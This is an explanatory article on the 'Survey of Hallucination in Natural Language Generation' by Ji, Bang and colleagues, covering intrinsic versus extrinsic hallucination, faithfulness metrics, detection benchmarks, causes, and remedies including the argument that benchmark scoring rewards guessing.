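# "Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation" by Ziwei Ji, Yejin Bang and co-authors

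## What is the survey, and what does it mean by hallucination?

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2023), by Ji, Lee and colleagues, is a review article about hallucination, which occurs when a computer program writes text that its input does not support. The 38-page article appeared in the journal ACM Computing Surveys (volume 55, issue 12) on 3 March 2023. All ten authors worked at the Center for Artificial Intelligence Research at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Ziwei Ji is the first author, and Yejin Bang is eighth in the journal's record, listed as Ye Jin Bang.

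In natural language generation, a computer produces text from an input such as an article, a table, a question or a conversation. Researchers had already reviewed hallucination in summarization and translation separately. Ji and colleagues wanted to compare hallucination across tasks. The journal abstract lists five: abstractive summarization (writing a summary in new words instead of copying sentences), dialogue, generative question answering, data-to-text generation and machine translation.

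Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) posted the first version to the preprint server arXiv on 8 February 2022, almost ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By November 2022 they had added a section on models that describe images, and an eleventh author, Wenliang Dai. In February 2024 they added a section on large language models, the general-purpose text models behind chatbots, with a definition of hallucination adapted to them. The latest version dates from July 2024. People who cite "Ji et al." for the definition of hallucination may therefore be using different versions.

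### The definition

Ji and colleagues trace the word "hallucination" to psychology, where it means a perception that feels real but has no outside stimulus. They see a likeness in generated text because hallucinated text is also convincing. It reads fluently and seems to be based on something real, so readers rarely notice it at first glance. Computer-vision researchers had used the word earlier in a positive sense. In 2000, "hallucinating" a face meant sharpening a poor picture of it.

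Ji and colleagues' general definition of hallucination is generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They treat faithfulness, which is agreement with the source the output has to be true to, as the opposite of hallucination. This is separate from factuality, which is agreement with the real world. They even count it as hallucination when a language model reproduces somebody's actual phone number from its training data, because the number wasn't in the input, though it may be correct.

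Ji, Bang and their co-authors divide hallucinations into two types. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, while extrinsic hallucinations are claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The running example is a short news passage about vaccines. According to the passage, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the initial 2014 outbreak. Scientists had to sequence the DNA of Ebola, identify possible vaccines and run successful trials. The passage ends with the statement that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready "this year", although clinical trials have already started.

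In one machine-written summary, the first Ebola vaccine was "approved in 2021". This error is intrinsic because it contradicts the passage, which gives the year as 2019. Elsewhere, Ji and colleagues use a variant in which the FDA rejected the vaccine in 2019. The year is now right, but the error is still intrinsic because the vaccine was approved, not rejected. Another summary reads, "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." The passage mentions trials but not their location, so the word "China" makes the sentence an extrinsic hallucination. It may well be true, but a reader who has only the passage can't tell.

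The passage also shows why faithfulness and factuality need separate names. It contains two errors, since scientists first identified Ebola in 1976, not 2014, and its genome is RNA, not DNA. A summary that repeated either error would be faithful to the passage but factually wrong.

Some researchers don't distinguish factuality from faithfulness. Dong and colleagues, for instance, treat the source document as the "fact", so a factual summary is the same as a faithful one. Ji and colleagues prefer to separate what the source contains from what is true of the world, because they find it clearer. Under their definition, an extrinsic hallucination can therefore be true. They grant that a true addition can supply background and make a text more informative, but most researchers still treat it with caution because nobody can verify it from the source.

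The section on images gives a simpler pair of examples, using a photograph of a chest of drawers. A caption that puts a mirror on top of the chest is an intrinsic hallucination, since anyone can see that there is no mirror. A caption that puts letters inside the drawers is extrinsic, because the photograph doesn't show what is in them.

### Where the two categories came from

Ji and colleagues took this distinction from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), in which Maynez, Narayan and colleagues at Google Research used it to count how often summarization systems hallucinate.

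They drew 500 articles at random from the test portion of a large collection of BBC news stories. Each story comes with a one-sentence summary, which is the introductory sentence the journalist wrote above it. Four systems summarized the same articles: a recurrent network that could copy words from the article, a convolutional network, and two Transformers, the design behind today's language models. One Transformer learned the task from scratch, and the other started from BERT, a model already trained on a large body of general text. With the journalists' sentences, that made 2,500 summaries. Three trained annotators compared each summary with its article, marked any words the article did not support, and labelled them intrinsic or extrinsic.

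The table gives the share of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word.

| Who wrote the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with copying | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer from scratch | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Transformer started from BERT | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

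The bottom row is the surprising one. By this count the journalists hallucinated about as often as the machines, and they added outside material more often than any of them. They knew things that the body of the article left out, and they put them in the opening sentence. (A system that trains on such pairs learns to add things too, but without the journalist's knowledge.)

The machines differed from the journalists in how seldom their additions were true. In a second round, annotators used the article, Wikipedia and Google Search to check the 1,869 machine summaries in which someone had marked a hallucination. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. Even for the BERT-based system, the best of the four, only 7.8% of all summaries were unfaithful to the article but true. That figure is probably an underestimate, since a summary counted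 as factual only if all three annotators agreed. Maynez and colleagues did not check the journalists' sentences in this round because they presumed them factual.

Still, some additions were true. One article reports that the Conservative politician Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London, but it doesn't give the year of the election. The journalist's summary correctly adds "2016", and so does the summary by a fifth system, a version of GPT-2 that the researchers left out of the human assessment because it scored poorly on automatic measures. Both additions count as extrinsic hallucinations. The GPT-2 summary also contains errors, calling the man "Zac Goldwin" and describing him as a would-be Labour candidate. Maynez and colleagues argued that additions like the year are acceptable if they are factual and improve the summary. Ji and colleagues are stricter, at least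 in their comparison of tasks, where they rate the tolerance for hallucination in summarization as "very low". Later in the survey, they acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on whether true additions are desirable.

Ji and colleagues present their definition for summarization as the one Maynez and colleagues gave in 2020, but the categories don't quite match. Maynez and colleagues classify hallucinations by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material in the article, and an extrinsic one adds material that isn't there. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", when the article described him as Labour's likely candidate. Maynez and colleagues call this intrinsic because it recombines the article's own terms, although they object only that the article doesn't confirm it. Under the survey's definition, an intrinsic hallucination must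 contradict the source, so this one would be extrinsic.

An error that Maynez and colleagues call extrinsic can also seem to be a contradiction under the survey's rule. Another system wrote about a "Nigel Goldsmith", which they call extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article. But the article names the man as Zac, so "Nigel" looks like a contradiction. Even the "2021" in the Ebola example does not appear in the passage, so the 2020 annotators might well have marked it extrinsic. The 17% to 20% of machine summaries with intrinsic errors therefore can't be reused as a rate of contradiction.

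### Five tasks and their sources

The two categories apply to summarization and the other four tasks, but what counts as the source varies by task, and so does how acceptable it is to add information that the source doesn't contain.

In data-to-text generation, the source is a table, a database record or something similar. Tolerance for hallucination is again very low, and the uses Ji and colleagues have in mind include describing tables of patient information and experimental results. In their example, a table for a basketball game gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses, but the generated report gives their record as 18-4, which is an intrinsic hallucination. According to the report, Houston had also won two games in a row and six of the last seven, which is extrinsic because the table has no earlier games. The report also puts the game on a Saturday, which none of the columns printed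 in the survey support. Ji and colleagues don't mention this.

One of the two forms of dialogue is task-oriented, where a system such as a hotel-booking assistant may have to turn a small structured message into a sentence. In the survey's example, the message contains a name, Pickwick Hotel, and a price range, moderate. The system contradicts the message if it writes that the hotel is in a high price range. It could also write that the hotel is in San Diego, which may be right but isn't in the message.

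In open-ended chat, the source is the conversation so far, together with any reference text given to the system. Ji and colleagues give the system a sentence about tennis's "Big Four": Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal, Novak Djokovic and Andy Murray. One reply names "Roger Nadal" as a favourite, combining two players, and they class this as intrinsic hallucination. Another picks Djokovic and adds that he has been among the world's top ten singles players. The addition is true and suits a chat about tennis, but it is extrinsic because the reference sentence has no rankings. Hallucination is more tolerable in chat because a reply has to engage the user as well as inform, so some invention is acceptable as long as it involves no severe factual problem. The source also includes the system's own turns, so a chatbot contradicts it by giving one name in reply to "What is your name?" and a different one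 to "May I ask your name?" Ji and colleagues are willing to count that as intrinsic.

In translation, the source is the sentence in the original language. In the survey's example, a Chinese sentence means "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday." The translation "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the source, changing the name and adding a negation. "Michael happily went to the bookstore with his friend" is an extrinsic hallucination because the source doesn't mention his mood or a friend.

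These examples sit a little oddly with the rest of the translation literature, in which, as Ji and colleagues report, most researchers keep the word for output that is completely disconnected from the source. Translation researchers also have categories of their own. Raunak and colleagues distinguish hallucinations that appear when someone slightly alters the input from "natural" ones, which they connect to noise in the training data. They divide the natural ones further:

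- A detached hallucination has nothing to do with the meaning of the source. A German sentence about the need for rigorous controls comes out as "Blood alone moves the wheel of history", and continues in that vein.
- An oscillatory hallucination gets stuck on a repeating phrase. A sentence about a production of 30 million pizzas in 1995 turns into a ramble about the United States that keeps coming back to "has been in".

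Ji and colleagues also count translations that jump abruptly to the end, and ones that stay mostly in the original language, as hallucinations. They don't say how much hallucination is tolerable in translation, but they clearly regard the stakes as high. A person who doesn't know both languages has a hard time noticing the error, and a made-up line in the instructions for a medicine could threaten a patient's life. They leave it to future work to set a measurable cut-off for when a bad translation becomes a hallucination.

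Generative question answering, in which a system writes an answer instead of copying one from a passage, fits the scheme least well. Ji and colleagues write that it has no standard definition of hallucination yet. They don't rate its tolerance for hallucination, but since the task calls for factually correct answers, the tolerance is unlikely to be high. In their comparison of tasks, they describe the research as mainly about intrinsic hallucination, with "the world knowledge" as the source. If the source is world knowledge, any plain factual error contradicts it and counts as intrinsic, and faithfulness becomes the same thing as factuality. Yet a few lines later, they explain why they keep the two apart.

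In their worked examples, Ji and colleagues check answers against Wikipedia pages, a narrower source than world knowledge. When a user asks "dow jones industrial average please?", a system answers that the Dow is an index of "30 major U.S. stock indexes". According to Wikipedia, the index covers 30 prominent companies, so they label the answer intrinsic. Another user asks for the "definition of sadduction", and the system answers that a Sadducee is a person who acts deceitfully. They label this answer extrinsic because the source documents cannot verify it. But the definition is false, since the Sadducees were a Jewish sect of the Second Temple period, as the same answer later mentions. If the source were world knowledge, the answer would be intrinsic because it contradicts that knowledge.

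So the label depends on the choice of source. Question-answering systems of the time normally searched for documents before answering, and those documents are a natural source. A model that answers from memory has no such documents, so its answers can only be checked against facts about the world.

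## How can hallucination be measured?

Researchers used to score generated text mainly by comparing it with a reference, an example output that a person had written. BLEU, a metric from translation, and ROUGE, from summarization, both count the words and short phrases the two texts share. Neither detects hallucinations well. If the reference is "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019," a summary that changes the year to 2021 still matches seven of the eight words, so it scores very well. "US regulators cleared a vaccine for Ebola in 2019" is true, but it matches only four.

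Ji and colleagues cite a finding that 25% of summaries from state-of-the-art summarization systems contained hallucinated content. The figure comes from *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (2019), by Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, who tested three systems on 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Nine crowdworkers judged each sentence. A summary counted as incorrect if any sentence contradicted the article or added something to it.

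| System | Incorrect summaries | ROUGE-1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network (2017) | 8% | 39.5 |
| Hybrid extractive-abstractive system (2018) | 26% | 40.9 |
| Bottom-up system (2018) | 25% | 41.5 |

The 25% figure is right for the two 2018 systems but not for the 2017 one, which reworded the articles less. The most accurate system had the lowest ROUGE score. With only 100 summaries per system, the 25% could be off by about eight points either way.

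That rate doesn't apply to summarization in general, either. In the BBC study by Maynez and colleagues, a similar copying network, trained on summaries that often added outside facts, hallucinated in about three quarters of its summaries.

### Checking the text against its source

Some metrics measure hallucination by comparing the output with the source. PARENT, a metric for text generated from tables, checks the output's words and phrases against both the table and the reference text. For chatbots, Knowledge F1 measures how many words a reply shares with the background sentence that the human speaker used in the original conversation.

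But a text can use the source's words in the wrong places. The invented "Roger Nadal" gets credit for both names because the source has a Roger and a Nadal. Falke and colleagues give a better example. An article said that Prince George would soon be an older brother, as the duchess was due to give birth in April. Using only words from that sentence, one system wrote that "prince george is due to give birth to her second child".

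Some metrics detect hallucination by comparing claims in the output with claims in the source. They use an extraction program to turn each sentence into a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, if the source says "Brad Pitt was born in 1963", the program produces (Brad Pitt, born-in, 1963). If the output yields (Brad Pitt, born-in, 1961), the dates don't match and the metric counts a hallucination. Extraction programs also make mistakes, which carry over into the score.

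Other metrics compare claims by way of questions:

1. A model reads the summary and writes a question with its answer, such as "When did the FDA approve the first Ebola vaccine?" and "2021".
2. Another model answers the same question from the source: "2019".
3. The metric compares the answers and lowers the score when they differ.

Ji and colleagues report that these scores correlate with human judgments of faithfulness substantially better than earlier metrics did. Still, either model can make mistakes, and the method misses an invented detail if no question covers it. It also can't identify which words are at fault.

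Natural language inference (NLI) looks like a more natural fit. In this task, a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. If the source is the premise and the output is the hypothesis, a contradiction is an intrinsic hallucination and a "neither" verdict is an extrinsic one. In practice, metrics usually merge the two into one score. Ji and colleagues asked for metrics that separate them, but according to *CHI* (2026), a paper that proposes a more detailed index, leading faithfulness metrics still return a single number whatever the type of error.

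NLI models also did poorly when researchers first used them off the shelf. Falke and colleagues tested five of them on 373 examples, each with a source sentence, a correct summary sentence and an incorrect one. The best model scored the incorrect sentence higher in 32% of examples, compared with 50% for guessing and 16% for people. In one example, the source said that a home built for a former Australian prime minister had opened for inspection a day after his death. All five models gave a probability of at least 96% that this entailed the incorrect sentence "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". Falke and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on word overlap, as simpler metrics do.

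Later researchers improved the method by splitting articles into sentences before comparing them. It remains in use. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) used it to score 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by recent language models.

Another remedy is to train a classifier on examples of hallucination. Few labelled examples existed at first, so some researchers made their own by inserting errors into correct text, while others paid people to label chatbot replies. Such training can teach a stricter standard than NLI does. In an example from Ji and colleagues, an NLI dataset might label "Putin is U.S. president" as entailed by "Putin is president", but by the standard of faithfulness it is a hallucination because the source doesn't support "U.S." However, a classifier may miss errors unlike the ones it learned from.

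Another metric looks for hallucinations without comparing facts. Researchers train two language models on the same example outputs, but give only one of them the sources as well. Each model then assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) in the text being tested. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a more probable token has a lower loss. The metric flags a token if the model without the sources has the lower loss on it.

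If the token "Diego" has a probability of 0.3 without the source and 0.1 with it, the losses are about 1.2 and 2.3, so the metric flags it. The final score is the share of tokens flagged, so 2 out of 10 gives 0.2. This weights all tokens equally, so a wrong dose in a 100-token medical summary may add only 0.01. A harmless word also counts in full, even if its loss is only slightly higher with the source.

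### Counting slots and objects

When the source is a short structured message, counting is simpler. The slot error rate for task-oriented dialogue is

(p + q) / N

where N is the number of slots (pieces of information) in the message, p is the number missing from the output and q is the number of extra ones. The Pickwick Hotel message has two slots, the name and the price range. If the system adds that the hotel is in San Diego, nothing is missing and one slot is extra, so the rate is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5.

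Leaving out the price range also gives 0.5, although the sentence then contains nothing false. If the system writes "high" instead of "moderate", a program that checks only whether a price range is present finds no error, while one that compares the values counts one slot missing and one extra, for a rate of 1.

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced a similar metric for image captions, called CHAIR, in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). One version divides the number of hallucinated objects by the total number of objects in the caption. If a caption mentions a dog, a ball and a bench, and only the bench is missing from the photograph, the score is one third. CHAIR needs a list of objects to look for, which contains 80 objects for one widely used set of photographs.

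Ji and colleagues print this formula with the wrong denominator, the number of objects in the ground truth, meaning those actually in the picture. If the photograph contained six listed objects, the same caption would score one sixth, and a caption with enough invented objects could score above 1. This appears to be a slip, since their next sentence describes the metric correctly. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022), which Ji co-wrote, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), a later paper that uses CHAIR, both have the right denominator.

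### Answers without a source

For chatbots that answer from memory, Ji and colleagues' 2024 update adds separate metrics, some of which supply a reference document after the model has answered. FActScore, for example, splits a biography into small claims and checks each against Wikipedia. If Wikipedia supports 16 of 20 claims, the score is 80%. A model can score well by writing very little, as Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in their paper introducing the *HalluLens* hallucination benchmark. The score measures agreement with Wikipedia, which is closer to factuality than to faithfulness.

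If there is no suitable document, researchers can use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own tokens. They take the average or the lowest probability and treat a low value as a sign of possible hallucination. But a token can be improbable just because there were several good ways to phrase the sentence, and many companies offer their models only through an interface that hides these probabilities.

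Repeated sampling can detect hallucination without references. The user asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and compares the answers. If the model gives a person's birth year as 1958, then 1961, then 1963, it has probably made it up. Ji and colleagues call this the more reliable of the two methods that don't use references, though less reliable than checking against them. It takes several times as much computation as generating one answer, as *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) notes. It also fails when a model gives the same wrong answer every time.

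To test whether models repeat common misconceptions, Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA from 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people would answer wrongly because of such misconceptions. When asked what cold weather tells us about global warming, for example, GPT-3 answered that global warming is a hoax. Ji and colleagues concluded from the results that fine-tuning models was a more promising route to truthfulness than making them larger, because larger models were better at learning the falsehoods on the web.

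Bang and colleagues call TruthfulQA saturated because its questions have entered training data, and they found faults in its answer key. For a question about where in Asia "weed" is legal, the official answer is that recreational use is illegal in every Asian country. But the question doesn't specify recreational use, and Thailand decriminalized cannabis for a time after the benchmark came out. The key also lists the author of the saying "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar" as unknown. A Llama model answered that people often attribute it to Freud without solid evidence, and the benchmark marked this wrong.

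The usual scoring method adds to the problem. It takes a list of possible answers and picks the one with the highest total log probability under the model, rather than looking at what the model writes. That answer may just be the one closest to the model's usual tone. Bang and colleagues examined the results for Llama 3.1 405B and found that more than 200 items, about 25% of the test, had been marked wrong when the model could have been right, though some of the disputed questions are ambiguous. These items alone kept the model from scoring above about 75%, so part of the apparent room for improvement may be bad marking.

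### Is hallucination easy to detect?

In their conclusion, Ji and colleagues call hallucination "relatively easy to detect" in summarization and translation, where the evidence is in the source. Later tests on summaries suggest that detection is harder than this.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, collected 660 summaries by ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had human annotators label them for hallucinations. They then tested a dozen detectors and reported balanced accuracy, the average of how often a detector catches a hallucinated summary and how often it passes a sound one. The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, scored 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

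That is a worst case by design, because Bao and colleagues picked articles whose summaries popular detectors had disagreed on, reasoning that software already catches the obvious errors. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Tamber, Bao and colleagues found that the best detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 83% to 85% on three other datasets. The best result on FaithBench was 69%, and dropping the ambiguous cases helped it get that high.

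Tamber and colleagues raised this to 84% with FaithJudge, which also gives the judging model other summaries of the same article with their human labels. This is useful for testing new models on articles that already have labeled summaries, but it doesn't help with a new document that has none.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, tested newer detectors on summaries by older systems. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human labels on 86% to 89% of summaries across two datasets. In SummEval, the larger dataset, only 18.4% of summaries count as hallucinated, so a detector that approved everything would score almost 82%. In QAGS-C, about half the summaries are hallucinated, so the models' 86% to 88% is a much larger improvement over the roughly 50% that such a detector would score.

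Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the original human labels. Two of the researchers reviewed cases of disagreement. Where the two models agreed with each other but not with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 71% of cases on QAGS-C and 87% on SummEval. However, the reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them.

"Relatively easy" is a fair description of detecting blatant errors, but too optimistic for subtle ones. All of these summaries come from models from 2024 or earlier. Today's detectors are probably better, but today's errors may also be harder to spot.

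Ji and colleagues report that hallucinations in translation don't affect a system's BLEU score, and that researchers often have to find them by hand. Some kinds are easy to catch. A program can find an oscillating translation by counting repeated phrases. It can also check the model's attention weights, which determine how much each source word contributes and tend to concentrate on one point when the output is hallucinatory. But a fluent sentence with one wrong name may not show either sign.

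### Human judgment

Ji and colleagues note that human evaluation is still one of the most common approaches because automatic metrics are imperfect. Annotators either rate how much hallucination a text contains or compare the text with another. Researchers also check automatic metrics against these human judgments, so the metrics can't be much more trustworthy than the judgments.

Those labels are less reliable than one might hope. Bao and colleagues used annotators who were mostly specialists in detecting hallucinations, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round, when the annotators worked alone, but rose a lot after they discussed their disagreements. Final agreement was 0.75 for summaries that were clearly sound or clearly bad, but 0.58 once the annotators had to separate out the questionable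 ones.

Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, reviewed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people evaluated hallucination, and found no consistent definition of the term. Many of the studies did not report what instructions the annotators received, how much they agreed, or who they were.

Datasets differ in how many annotators must object before a summary counts as hallucinated, and this can change the result. In the version of SummEval that Atasoy and colleagues used, a summary counts as hallucinated if any of three experts gives it less than full marks for consistency. In QAGS-C, two of three annotators must reject the same sentence. A summary that only one annotator faults is therefore labeled hallucinated under the SummEval rule but not under the QAGS-C rule.

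## What causes hallucination, and what reduces it?

Ji and colleagues trace hallucination either to a system's training data or to how the system learns and generates text, and they group the remedies the same way. Most systems in their 2023 article learned a single task from pairs of sources and references. The general-purpose models that replaced them share only some of these causes.

### Causes in the data

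The main data-related cause of hallucination is source-reference divergence, where the reference contains information that its source does not. For example, WikiBio, a dataset for training systems to write biographies, uses the infobox of a Wikipedia article (the panel of basic facts beside the text) as the source and the article's first sentence as the reference. That sentence wasn't written from the infobox, and Ji and colleagues cite a finding by Dhingra and colleagues that 62% of the first sentences contain information missing from the infobox.

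An infobox might give a footballer's name and date of birth, while the first sentence of her biography adds that she is Brazilian. A system trained on thousands of such pairs learns that biographies mention a nationality, so it may add one even when the infobox has none. Systems trained on the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied also learn to add unsupported details. Such mismatches between source and text are hard to avoid in conversation, since people naturally bring up facts and opinions that aren't in any reference text.

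One way to reduce hallucination is to rewrite the reference texts. For ToTTo, a dataset of Wikipedia tables with certain cells highlighted, annotators took real Wikipedia sentences and deleted whatever the table did not support. They also removed phrases that made sense only in the original article, replaced words like "he" with names, and fixed the grammar. Annotators could instead write faithful sentences from scratch, but those tend to be less varied.

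Filtering needs less human work. A program scores every pair with a hallucination metric, ranks the pairs and drops the worst. This can throw out a useful sentence because of one unsupported phrase, so some researchers work on single tokens instead. In translation, Zhou and colleagues used a detector to label the tokens that the source didn't support and left them out of the training loss, so the system still learned from the rest of the sentence. Ji and colleagues report that this improved BLEU scores and greatly reduced hallucination.

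Filippova kept all the training data and estimated how much hallucination each example contained. She added that level to the input as a control code, so users can ask for the lowest level. A chatbot could use a higher level than a program that summarizes medical records.

Researchers can also add information to the source. If a basketball table gives scores of 108 and 96, a program can calculate the 12-point margin and add it to the input, so the system doesn't have to work it out.

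### Causes in the model

Clean data is not enough. Parikh and colleagues, who made ToTTo, found that systems still hallucinated when the references hardly diverged from their sources.

Most of these systems had an encoder, which turned the source into numbers, and a decoder, which used the numbers to write the output one token at a time. An encoder that has learned false associations can cause the decoder to hallucinate. To improve how their summarization system represented the article, Huang and colleagues added a second encoder that read a graph of facts extracted from it. They also used reinforcement learning, in which a system writes many outputs and learns from the score each one gets. Part of the score came from a quiz. A program made multiple-choice questions from the human summary, and a question-answering model answered them from the machine's summary. A summary that mixed up who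 did what would score badly. But if the human summary contains a detail that the article doesn't support, a question about that detail rewards the system for including it.

The decoder can also attend to the wrong part of the source and mix up two similar entities, as in "Roger Nadal". Dziri and colleagues corrected such errors in dialogue after the chatbot wrote its reply. One model marked the suspect names, and another searched a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, for replacements. The chatbot needed no retraining. Ji and colleagues warn that such corrections tend to make the text ungrammatical.

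In question answering, the system often has to find the answer among several documents, some of them redundant or contradictory. Li and colleagues trained their system both to extract the evidence for an answer and to write the answer, so that the decoder could use the evidence as well as the original input. Data-to-text researchers often use content planning instead, in which one model chooses the facts and their order (say, the winner, its record, the opponent and the score) and another turns the plan into sentences. This keeps the text closer to the source table, but a mistake in the plan carries over into the text and can get worse there.

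Random sampling also causes hallucination. To make text more varied, a decoder may choose at random among the k most probable next tokens, a method called top-k sampling. If the correct year, "2019", has a probability of 90% and "2021" has 10%, the decoder will write the wrong year about one time in ten. Always choosing the most probable token would avoid this error. Dziri and colleagues found that hallucination rose with this kind of diversity. Another team reduced the randomness over the course of each sentence, because it was most harmful near the end. Reducing randomness also makes the text duller.

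Exposure bias arises because the decoder continues from the correct preceding words during training but from its own words in use. If a translation system writes "Jerry" instead of "Michael", it has to continue from a kind of mistake that was absent from its training, and errors can accumulate as the text gets longer. One remedy in translation, scheduled sampling, sometimes replaces the correct words with the system's own during training. Wang and Sennrich used minimum risk training, which scores whole translations the system produces.

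Large pre-trained models bring a further cause: parametric knowledge, which can override the input. Context-aware decoding, which Ji and colleagues added in 2024, counters this by running the model both with and without the source and favouring tokens that the source makes more likely. Suppose a passage gives 2019 as the year of a vaccine's approval, but the model's training favours 2021:

| Token | Probability without the passage | Probability with it | Score |
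|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50² / 0.80 = 0.31 |
| 2019 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40² / 0.05 = 3.20 |

Ordinary decoding would still prefer 2021. The adjusted score, which squares the probability with the passage and divides by the probability without it, prefers 2019. (The method has a setting for how strongly to adjust, and this is one choice.)

Ji and colleagues describe dozens of methods but seldom say how much each one reduced hallucination. The experiments also used different datasets and metrics, so it is hard to tell from the survey which methods work best. Researchers had concentrated on intrinsic hallucination because extrinsic hallucination was harder to reduce, but the extrinsic kind was far more common in the BBC study.

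### Remedies for large language models

By 2024, researchers were mostly trying to reduce hallucination in existing models. OpenAI had made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 further on examples of good answers and then on human feedback. Ji and colleagues report that InstructGPT's hallucination rate was 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where the answer should come from the input. Both models are now out of date.

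Inference-time intervention changes a model's internal activations as it generates text. Researchers at Harvard found that a simple classifier could use those activations to separate true statements from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model answered questions. They picked the attention heads whose activations best separated the two and, at every token, shifted those activations in the direction associated with truth. This took only a few hundred labelled examples. Ji and colleagues report that it raised truthfulness on the TruthfulQA test from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of Meta's Llama model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Bang and colleagues later criticized TruthfulQA's answer key, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

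Ji and colleagues warn that these remedies may make a model too cautious or less creative, and that reducing hallucination in one language may increase it in another.

### Does retrieval help?

Retrieval, which fetches documents and adds them to the input, seems like the obvious remedy for a model that lacks a fact, and early evidence supported it. Ji and colleagues report that when Shuster and colleagues added retrieval to chatbots, the chatbots hallucinated substantially less and conversed just as well.

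The 2024 update is more cautious about retrieval, citing an argument by Zhang and colleagues that it improves performance without consistently reducing hallucination, because the user's question may not match the documents. The model may then make a false connection, or use its parametric knowledge even though it has the right document. Zhang and colleagues' system, MixAlign, tries to match the conditions in the question to those in the documents, and asks the user for clarification if it can't.

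A model may also get no documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a task would normally require a search but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't mention the missing tool. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. The test doesn't measure whether retrieval makes answers more accurate.

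### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training produces errors even when the data is perfect, and that tests then reward models for guessing. The survey's list doesn't include this explanation. The paper introduces it with an example in which a user asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

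The argument about training concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training as assistants. It turns the model into a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid. Let V be the number of valid statements and E the number of plausible errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Its test consists half of valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half of random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

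error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the share of real text that the classifier accepts and the share of the model's own output that it accepts.

Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a tenth of all errors and wrongly rejects a tenth of the valid text. The model gives each accepted error a probability above the threshold of 1/E, so together these errors make up more than a tenth of its output. If the model is well calibrated, about another tenth of its output must fall below the threshold. Valid statements can account for only a small part of that, at most V/E, so the rest must be errors. With a misclassification rate of 10%, the model therefore produces errors at least about 20% of the time.

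Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern. If the training data doesn't contain someone's birthday, a model can't distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen.

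In 2024, Ji and colleagues left open whether hallucination has a lower bound and how it relates to writing one token at a time. The proof partly answers both questions, since it gives a lower bound for base models and doesn't depend on them writing token by token.

Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination isn't inevitable, because a program could answer only what it can look up in a database or work out with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Companies could train models to say "I don't know" more often, but the usual tests discourage it. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only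 partial credit.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (Their paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula.) If a model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should say "I don't know". If it is 90% sure, its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. Other researchers had already penalized wrong answers in specialized hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want the best-known benchmarks to do so too, and to state the penalty openly.

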